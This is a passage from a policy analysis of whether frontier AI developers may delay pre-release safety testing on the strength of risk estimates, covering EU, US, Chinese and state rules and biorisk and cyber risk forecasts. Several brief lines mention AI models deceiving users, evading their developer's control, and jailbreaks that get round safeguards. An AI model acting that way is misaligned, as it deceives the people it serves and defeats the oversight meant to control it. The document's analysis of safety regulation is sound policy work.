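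A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice must show compliance with Article 55 in some other way, and its lawyers could rely more heavily on the article's lack of a date for testing. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the duties apply to models offered in the EU, so a company could release a model elsewhere first and finish its tests before offering it in Europe.

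Article 46 of the Act permits postponement for a different kind of product, high-risk AI systems. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider will need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it sells a system for sensitive uses such as running critical infrastructure. A national authority will be able to authorise a system for a limited period while the assessment is under way. The authority must have "exceptional reasons", such as public security or the protection of life and health, and must itself conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities will be able to use a system before it is authorised, but they must request authorisation without undue delay and stop using the system if the authority refuses.

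The exception in Article 46 is for systems the public urgently needs. A provider that could show only that its system was very unlikely to hurt anyone would not qualify. There is no equivalent exception for general-purpose models under Article 55.

### A waiver for US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, comes closer to accepting an estimate in place of a test. It governs how federal agencies use AI and doesn't restrict what developers release. An agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it. A system is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect matters such as people's rights or safety.

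The agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, and can revoke them.

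Suppose a disaster agency wants to use a model to sort emergency calls during a two-week flood, but the required test takes six weeks. The officer could grant a waiver after concluding that more people would die without the tool than from its mistakes. This is the comparison of expected harm with the losses from delay, except that both are measured in lives. An estimate that the tool was almost harmless would support a waiver, but it would not be enough if the agency could easily manage without the tool.

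The critical-operations ground for a waiver is looser. An officer who relies on it must still assess the risk, but need not find that skipping the test makes anyone safer. The waiver clause also sets no limit on how uncertain the assessment may be, and the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor contained much the same waiver, so two administrations with different views on AI have accepted waivers of this kind.

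It is a limited precedent for frontier models, because an agency can stop using a tool and usually knows who is affected. A developer that releases a frontier model to the public does not know who will use it or what they will try, and may be unable to recall it.

### Security assessments in China

China requires an assessment before public release, mostly of the content a model produces. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Earlier rules require providers of such services to submit the assessment before going online. The measures do not apply to companies that use generative AI only internally, without offering it to the public in mainland China.

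A technical standard of February 2024 requires a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for each round of testing. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider must also check that the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers harmless ones. Unacceptable content includes political subversion, discrimination and infringement of privacy.

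China's measures contain no exception for a provider that estimates the risk to be low. A provider may be able to avoid the filing by offering its model only to businesses for internal work. A company could also pass the assessment without anyone finding out whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen. The measures are therefore an example of a fixed check before release, but they provide little evidence on how such a rule would work for dangerous capabilities.

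### Disclosure and audits in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not specify which tests they must run. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reviews its assessments when deciding on release. Frontier developers must also publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. Large developers must include summaries of the risk assessments carried out under the framework and of their results.

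The duty to test therefore comes from the developer's own promises. If its framework commits it to a biology test before every release, skipping the test breaks the law and can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could also include a rule from the start that lets it postpone a test when the estimated risk is below some figure. SB 53 would then require the developer to follow that rule and be open about it. This would let outsiders criticise a postponement, though they may learn of it only on the day of release.

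Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy at thezvi, doubts that such documents bind an unwilling company. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice. A company may have innocent reasons for separating what the law requires from what it hopes to do, but a test promised only in the more ambitious document may not be legally required.

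New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Release would then have depended on a judgement of risk, whether or not the model had been tested. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, so it also relies on published frameworks and reports.

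DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the only one of the three laws to require third-party audits. These begin in 2028 and take place annually, according to *United States*, a law firm summary by Jonathan Tam. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own procedures. If a company releases a model in February without the test it promised in its framework, the auditor may discover this in December. The prospect of an audit may discourage the company from skipping the test, but the company doesn't have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

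California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards, require independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Newsom has already signed two bills that would help implement them by creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

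The recommendations are not law. The recommendation to test at every stage seems to rule out releasing an untested model, but its wording leaves open whether every test must finish before the next stage begins. A regulator could accept a short test before release and a longer one afterwards, and would then need a way to decide which models qualify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, predicts that California's choices will matter well beyond the state.

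### A bar on deployment without compliance

Congress has passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models. The most direct proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "No person may deploy" such a model without taking part in the programme and handing over materials such as the weights on request.

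The bill has no waiver, no exception for models that seem harmless and no clause on postponement. Risk estimates appear in it only as a result of the tests, which are meant to collect data "on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". A developer's own risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have no legal effect.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not clearly require testing to be finished before a model is deployed. The programme must "offer" testing and give the developer a report on the results, but the bar on deployment applies to developers that do not participate. A developer could therefore enrol, deliver its model's weights and claim the right to release the model the next day. The department could reply that participating means completing the tests. The bill also does not state that a model must pass. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis from the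 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the requirement as one of disclosure before deployment. Its main criticism is that the bill does not cover training and internal use.

The bill's penalty is at least $1 million a day. In the worked example, a six-week delay costs $50 million, and the minimum fine for ignoring the rule over the same six weeks would be $42 million. A company that expected only the minimum fine would save $8 million by breaking the law. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a fine larger than the cost of the delay.

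The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AGORA's copy from February 2026 still lists it as a proposal.

### The FRONTIER Act and the weighing of benefits

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, gives estimates a larger role. It requires the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations, which assess whether each developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessors must consider "the probability and magnitude" of both.

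This would write something like the expected-value comparison into federal law, but the definition does not address uncertainty. The wide estimate from the worked example has a median probability of 0.3%, a mean of about 2.2% and a possible harm of $10 billion. If the model's expected benefits are $100 million, it is acceptable when assessors multiply the harm by the median, which gives $30 million, but not when they use the mean, which gives about $221 million. The bill leaves the choice of method to the assessors' approved plans and to later regulations. It also leaves open whether a company's profits count as benefits.

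The bill does not use this comparison to set the date of a test. Three provisions deal with timing:

- Under section 4, a developer publishes a report "before, or concurrently with" release, listing the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework and their results.
- Under section 5, an independent assessor reports at least every six months, on a schedule that need not match any release.
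- Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Section 4 has the same weakness as SB 53. If a developer's framework allowed it to test later, its report could truthfully list no completed biology test. New regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks and might close this gap by requiring certain tests before release, but the bill itself does not. The bill expressly allows only publication to be delayed. If a release is confidential for security reasons, the developer can hold back the public report as long as the Commerce Department receives it on time.

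The six-month cycle also leaves a gap, because a model finished a month after one assessment could be on the market for five months before the next scheduled report. The department can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a substantial change to a model, and the assessor must report within seven days if it finds that new abilities invalidate an earlier conclusion. These provisions could bring the outside check forward, but only if someone notices the need for it. They apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

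Section 8 would let the Secretary stop an untested model based on a judgement of risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, even without a technical assessment. The order would last up to 45 days and could lead to a final order of 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. The lack of a test would not be enough to stop a model, because the government would first have to find an imminent danger. It might be unable to do so when nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

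The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so another suspension like that of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have to follow it. This would better protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would not help officials who had doubts about an untested model and no evidence of imminent danger.

Reactions to the bill largely depend on what people compare it with. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it unusually promising. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart", but now with "a big stick attached". Both descriptions fit the text, which provides strong means to learn about a model and to stop it in an emergency but never requires a test result before release.

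### Proposals without a published text

In November 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power. Maloy wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her position supports requiring evidence before release in principle, but the announcement does not specify what evidence companies would need or mention exceptions, and the sponsors are still writing the bill.

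Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that takes a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would give developers a duty of care aimed at preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge such a decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. If a duty of care did not list required tests, a court might accept a well-founded risk estimate as evidence that a company had been careful enough. Postponing a test would then be easier to reconcile with the duty than with a fixed testing requirement.

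Democrat Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It is relevant to proposals to postpone tests because it would reduce the harm from a model that turned out to be dangerous after release. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

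### What developers have proposed

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal of 9 September 2026, which includes common testing protocols, independent assessment and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It may reveal that a model deceives its users, for example, but would not necessarily show whether an obedient model could help a biologist build a weapon. If the gates covered only alignment, the proposal might not require the six-week biology test before deployment.

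A gate also needs a rule for late evaluators. If the September gates had the same exception for missed deadlines as OpenAI's June proposal, a company could release an unevaluated model without having to produce any risk estimate. Stanciuc remarks that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the June proposal's requirements can only be met in sequence, because the severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress imposed the duty before the methods were ready, developers would have to stop releasing models or obtain an exemption. A legislator who wanted to prevent postponement would therefore have to consider the state of testing when setting the law's starting date.

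Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, be open about the findings and submit to periodic independent evaluation. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

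Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require periodic evaluations, which need not come before a release. Under the draft, the government would need a judge's agreement to stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act directly. A judge could protect a company from a badly founded government estimate, but seeking the judge's agreement could delay action by days when the only evidence was preliminary.

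Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) is more critical in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, arguing that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. He thinks Anthropic's business interests influenced the draft. CNA describes part of the draft as barring every other department and official from suspending a model, which gives some support to Hashim's argument.

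On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes basing it on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

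Amodei keeps risk assessment and testing as separate requirements, so a company could not satisfy one by doing the other. He also argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that AI therefore has no fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 depends on the safeguards working, and a company that has not tested them has not shown that they do.

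The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes one of Amodei's proposals, a period of 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a new frontier model to train its successors. The wait would give researchers time for safety tests and better security. A low risk estimate would not shorten it unless the law added exceptions. The rule would apply to internal use and would not delay release to customers.

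Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks what would happen to a company that wrote a risk report with no substance or ignored a bad test result. He points out that the large developers already test before release, so merely requiring tests would change little for them. Others consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Under such a ban, a covered model would be illegal regardless of its test results or risk estimates.

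### Whether states could require more

Whether states can require tests depends partly on Congress. As introduced, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including third-party evaluation. The clause specifically covers any requirement to obtain approval as a condition of release. It would probably have blocked the independent testing that California's experts recommended in November, without requiring a federal test before release instead.

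Trahan has since changed course and on 19 November published a summary of a new version that would keep stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Amodei's November essay also favours a federal minimum that states can exceed, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal law override state rules only narrowly, and only if the federal rules met its minimum conditions.

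Technology companies argue the opposite. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants a single national standard, and its president has warned that restrictive rules "not calibrated for risk" may end up in court. The association's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. A national standard would spare developers from running similar six-week tests for several states, whether the national test was strict or weak.

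The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House. President Donald Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress, and he could veto a bill that required a test before release.

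## Forecasts, risk models and how uncertain the estimates are

The FRONTIER Act would have assessors consider the probability and magnitude of a catastrophe, and a developer seeking to postpone a test would need much the same figures. Since 2025, researchers have published a few such estimates, mostly for biological attacks and cyberattacks. The central estimates for epidemics are fairly close together, but the ranges around them are wide. The estimates also cover the risk across society as a whole rather than the risk from releasing a single model.

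### Surveys about epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute describes its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* as the largest survey so far. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The institute also asked for estimates assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

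This survey uses capability test results as conditions for its forecasts. A test can show whether AI has matched the virologists, but the increase in estimated risk from 0.3% to 1.5% comes from the experts' judgement.

Safeguards made almost as much difference. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A company that quoted the lower figure before testing its safeguards would be assuming that they worked and relying on a screening law it does not control.

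The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. This interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the experts' median answer, and it would narrow if more people took part, even if they disagreed just as much.

A later survey shows the disagreement more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so a developer could cite the survey for a risk 200 times lower than the one a critic could cite it for.

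The respondents also estimated how the risk would change with the results of a future laboratory trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with access to language models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. Evaluators can use these estimates to convert a test result into a rough probability, although the conversion is a matter of opinion.

These surveys cannot directly support a claim about one release. In the first survey, the risk rises by 1.2 percentage points when AI matches the virologists. If a dozen comparable models contributed equally to this increase, each would account for 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the hypothetical company's estimate of 1 in 100,000. Yet each of the twelve developers could truthfully argue that withholding its model would change little, because attackers could use one of the others. A regulator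 that accepted this argument from all twelve would allow the full increase in risk.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds an estimate from separate steps. He considers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and leaves out states and weapons such as anthrax. His model has six parameters:

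- how many people there are of a given type, for example about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of those could also manage the practical side, such as getting past DNA screening and the police
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
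- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus in a randomised trial, and a panel of experts judges that AI can help produce satisfactory plans for an attack. If AI systems reach both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, he estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% without such AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

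Righetti's figures are similar to the Forecasting Research Institute's, but they are not independent confirmation, because he used data from the institute's survey and the institute helped to run his review. The two sets of figures are also not strictly comparable, since he includes smaller epidemics but counts only those caused by lone attackers.

The risk model also shows how much a pre-release test could contribute. A laboratory trial informs the second parameter, which matters a great deal. In the AI scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. But no test of an AI model can reveal how many of them want to cause an epidemic. Righetti estimates this from past terrorism, other kinds of violence and surveys, and his upper estimate for each group is about 100 or more times his lower one.

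Historical records may miss most of the relevant cases. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is more than thirty times the rate of public incidents. Police and intelligence agencies may have files that would narrow this gap, but more testing by a developer would not.

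In the AI scenario, the top of Righetti's 90% interval is about 85 times the bottom. If a perfect test showed exactly how many people would be able to engineer a virus, a rough calculation puts that ratio at about 23, assuming errors in the parameters are independent and roughly lognormal. In the worked example of the $50 million delay, postponing stopped being worthwhile when the ratio was about 53. The costs and medians are different, so this compares only the widths of the intervals. But it suggests that a good test could make an estimate precise enough to matter for the decision, while still leaving a lot of uncertainty.

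Righetti's central estimate for the AI scenario is 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the distribution is lognormal and the central estimate is its median, the mean is about 58,000, and a company comparing the cost of delay with the central estimate would understate the average harm by a factor of about four.

### Cyberattacks and broader assessments

Cyberattacks are more common than biological attacks, so analysts have more data to start from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the risk management research organisation SaferAI, divides the subject into nine scenarios, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful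 attack does, then combine these estimates to get the expected economic damage per year.

They first estimate this damage for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence and past cases. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a certain score on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of cybersecurity skills. The scores come from capability tests, but experts judge how much a model with a given score would help attackers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had described the same basic approach earlier that year.

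Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study for one of the nine scenarios, in which they made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, because recruiting enough people for every scenario is difficult. They combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each estimated range. The AI models available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks would have increased it much further.

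Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain at the ability levels that new frontier models are most likely to reach.

The simulated experts often predicted a smaller increase in risk than the human experts and were less uncertain, especially at high levels of capability. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. A developer that used simulated experts could get a lower central estimate and a narrower interval, both of which would help its case for postponing tests. A regulator would need to know whether humans or simulated experts produced such an estimate before accepting it.

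The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues covers a wider range of harms. Assessors trace how a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use could each lead to harm. They then reconcile these scenarios with results from benchmarks and red-teaming, choose bands for probability and severity, and combine them in a report card. The paper supplies a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators to fill in, so the results depend on who uses it and what evidence they have.

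| Source | Who makes the estimate | Central figure and spread | What capability tests contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Whether AI has reached the specified level |
| Parry and colleagues | 77 forecasters and experts | 0.3% for 2028; the middle half of answers runs from 0.005% to 1% | The share of novices who succeed in the laboratory |
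| Righetti | One author, with 11 reviewers | 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0%; the second figure has a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13% | Laboratory success and the quality of attack plans |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine human experts for one scenario, plus simulated experts | Higher expected damage in seven of nine scenarios | Scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Whoever applies the method | Bands for probability and severity | Evidence for choosing the bands |

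### How the forecasts turned out

A few of these forecasts can already be checked. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached this level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the forecasters were therefore wrong by more than five years about a capability they had associated with a fivefold increase in risk.

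An estimate based on the date experts expected would have been much too reassuring. In early 2025, a company might have argued that virology tests could wait because hardly any expert expected a model to do so well that year, but testing showed that a model did.

Forecasters, however, overestimated how much language models would help in practice. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with the models would complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did. For the group with internet access alone, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%.

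Virologists made the least accurate forecasts. The median virologist predicted 40% for the group with language models, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology. Still, the choice of panel can affect a risk estimate. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, so a developer who wanted a low estimate could choose a panel of superforecasters.

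The two mistakes do not suggest a simple correction, because raising every estimate would have improved the forecasts for the virology test but made the trial forecasts worse. Forecasters may have underestimated how quickly models would improve at written tests and overestimated how much those improvements would help with laboratory work. Parry and colleagues likewise note that benchmark results have outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations, even though the trial results fell short of expectations.

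Experts' estimates may not change as conditional forecasts imply, even after the condition is met. The first survey implied that the median estimate should rise from 0.3% towards 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. Yet the median was still 0.3% in the later survey, which the institute began planning no earlier than August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents and the definition of an outbreak were different. Some respondents may not have heard about the o3 result, while others may have decided that the virology test was a poor guide to danger once a model had passed it. But a regulator that had written the 1.5% figure into a rule would have relied on a prediction that other experts did not share a few months later.

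### Why a good record would not be enough

Better forecasts of capability would help a regulator decide when to hire evaluators and help a developer plan a test before the model is ready. But they would not show that anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had forecast the trial most accurately. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, not far from the 0.3% for the whole sample. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. These respondents had all predicted the novices' performance well, but they disagreed about what it meant for the danger to society.

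The respondents' estimates moved closer together after they learned the trial results. Of the 65 people who completed a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial gave them better information, which is a good reason to converge. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can lead people to agree on an answer even if it is wrong.

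Waiting to see which risk estimate is right would take too long. Suppose one analyst puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the first analyst is right and 86% if the second is, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Favouring the lower estimate by 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without an epidemic, and by then neither estimate would apply to the AI systems in use.

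Scoring forecasters on many different rare events may not solve this problem. If a thousand events each have a 0.3% chance of happening, about three should happen, but three would also be unremarkable if the true rate were half or twice as high. And someone who is good at estimating the risk of rare floods may still be bad at judging how many people would use AI to build a weapon.

Analysts can also disagree widely when they use similar methods. Righetti gives the example of two researchers who reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models. He adds that, without long records, it is hard to tell whether a rare event should happen once in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years. A tenfold difference can change whether postponing a test is justified. In the worked example, a 1 in 100 chance that the model is dangerous justifies the six-week delay, but a 1 in 1,000 chance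 does not.

### What "low" and "very low" leave out

Developers often describe risk in words. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, its reports on new models, use ratings such as "very low" and "low". Readers can tell from these ratings that Anthropic considers one risk greater than another, but not how much greater.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that a useful description of risk should cover how severe the consequences could be, how uncertain they are, and how strong the evidence behind the judgement is. They studied hiring software and found that only one of 21 common fairness metrics could express probabilistic uncertainty. Their requirements for describing risk are also useful for a system card.

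A bare label such as "very low" does not identify the harm or the period it covers, give a range, or separate the risk the model adds from the risk that already existed. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Many people would call both figures very low. But if the outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 5 at the lower figure and 1,000 at the higher one.

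A developer might call a risk low after months of testing with expert biologists, or after a few multiple-choice quizzes. Further testing might add little in the first case but could completely change the estimate in the second. Someone deciding whether to postpone a test therefore needs to know how strong the evidence is, as well as what the estimate is.

There are good reasons to describe risk in words rather than numbers. A figure such as 0.0013% would suggest more precision than anyone has, and readers might remember the figure and forget the caveats. Righetti notes that many terrorism specialists recommend combining numbers with qualitative judgement because attacks are so rare. The text of a system card can also explain the basis for a label.

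British nuclear regulation uses numbers to define verbal risk labels. Koessler and colleagues report that a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. An AI developer could define its labels in a similar way, using the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. If it then called a risk "very low" to justify postponing a test, others could at least compare that risk with the downsides of waiting, and later check whether similar claims had proved accurate.

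### Catastrophes missing from the list

Carpenter and colleagues point out that analysts cannot list every possible catastrophe, so even a careful calculation may leave out the largest danger. Current practice falls short even for foreseeable dangers. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A risk estimate based on an incomplete list is likely to be too low. Any interval around it is likely to be too low as well, because it normally describes uncertainty only about the scenarios in the model.

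Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar criticism of developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their paper, part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. They found that the companies listed known risks and planned for them, but none had a process for estimating the total risk or the chance that they had missed something.

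Collman and colleagues' clearest example concerns persuasion. Anthropic's framework described highly persuasive AI as a possible risk but left it out of the company's commitments because it was not yet well understood. They argue that poor understanding is a reason to report high uncertainty, and that to set the risk aside, a company would have to argue that it was below some stated level.

They want companies to publish numbers for all sources of risk, including ones nobody has identified, even if the numbers are guesses. This is hard to reconcile with Carpenter and colleagues' argument that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot list the possible events. A company could include a single allowance for "anything else". Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous buffer for unforeseen failures, but nobody knows how large such an allowance should be.

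The size of the allowance could decide whether postponing a test is justified. In the worked example, adding a quarter of a percentage point to the narrow estimate would be enough to favour testing first. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to add that much or half as much, and no data would settle the disagreement.

Carpenter and colleagues propose having separate groups write and assess scenarios, which could reduce the problem. They base the idea on a US insurance programme in which the government describes a terrorist attack in detail and insurers estimate their losses. One scenario specified the wind direction and the Atlanta street corner where a radioactive car bomb would explode. Similarly detailed accounts of AI catastrophes could also calm exaggerated fears, since a frightening story may look less likely once someone has to fill in every step. The scenario writers would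 still fail to imagine some catastrophes.

Defenders of risk models usually argue that people already make these judgements, and that numbers make them easier to criticise. Murray and colleagues argue that published estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree. Righetti has put his model online so that readers can change its assumptions. Someone who thinks he overestimates the number of would-be attackers can enter a lower figure and see how much the estimate changes, which isn't possible when a risk is only described as "low".

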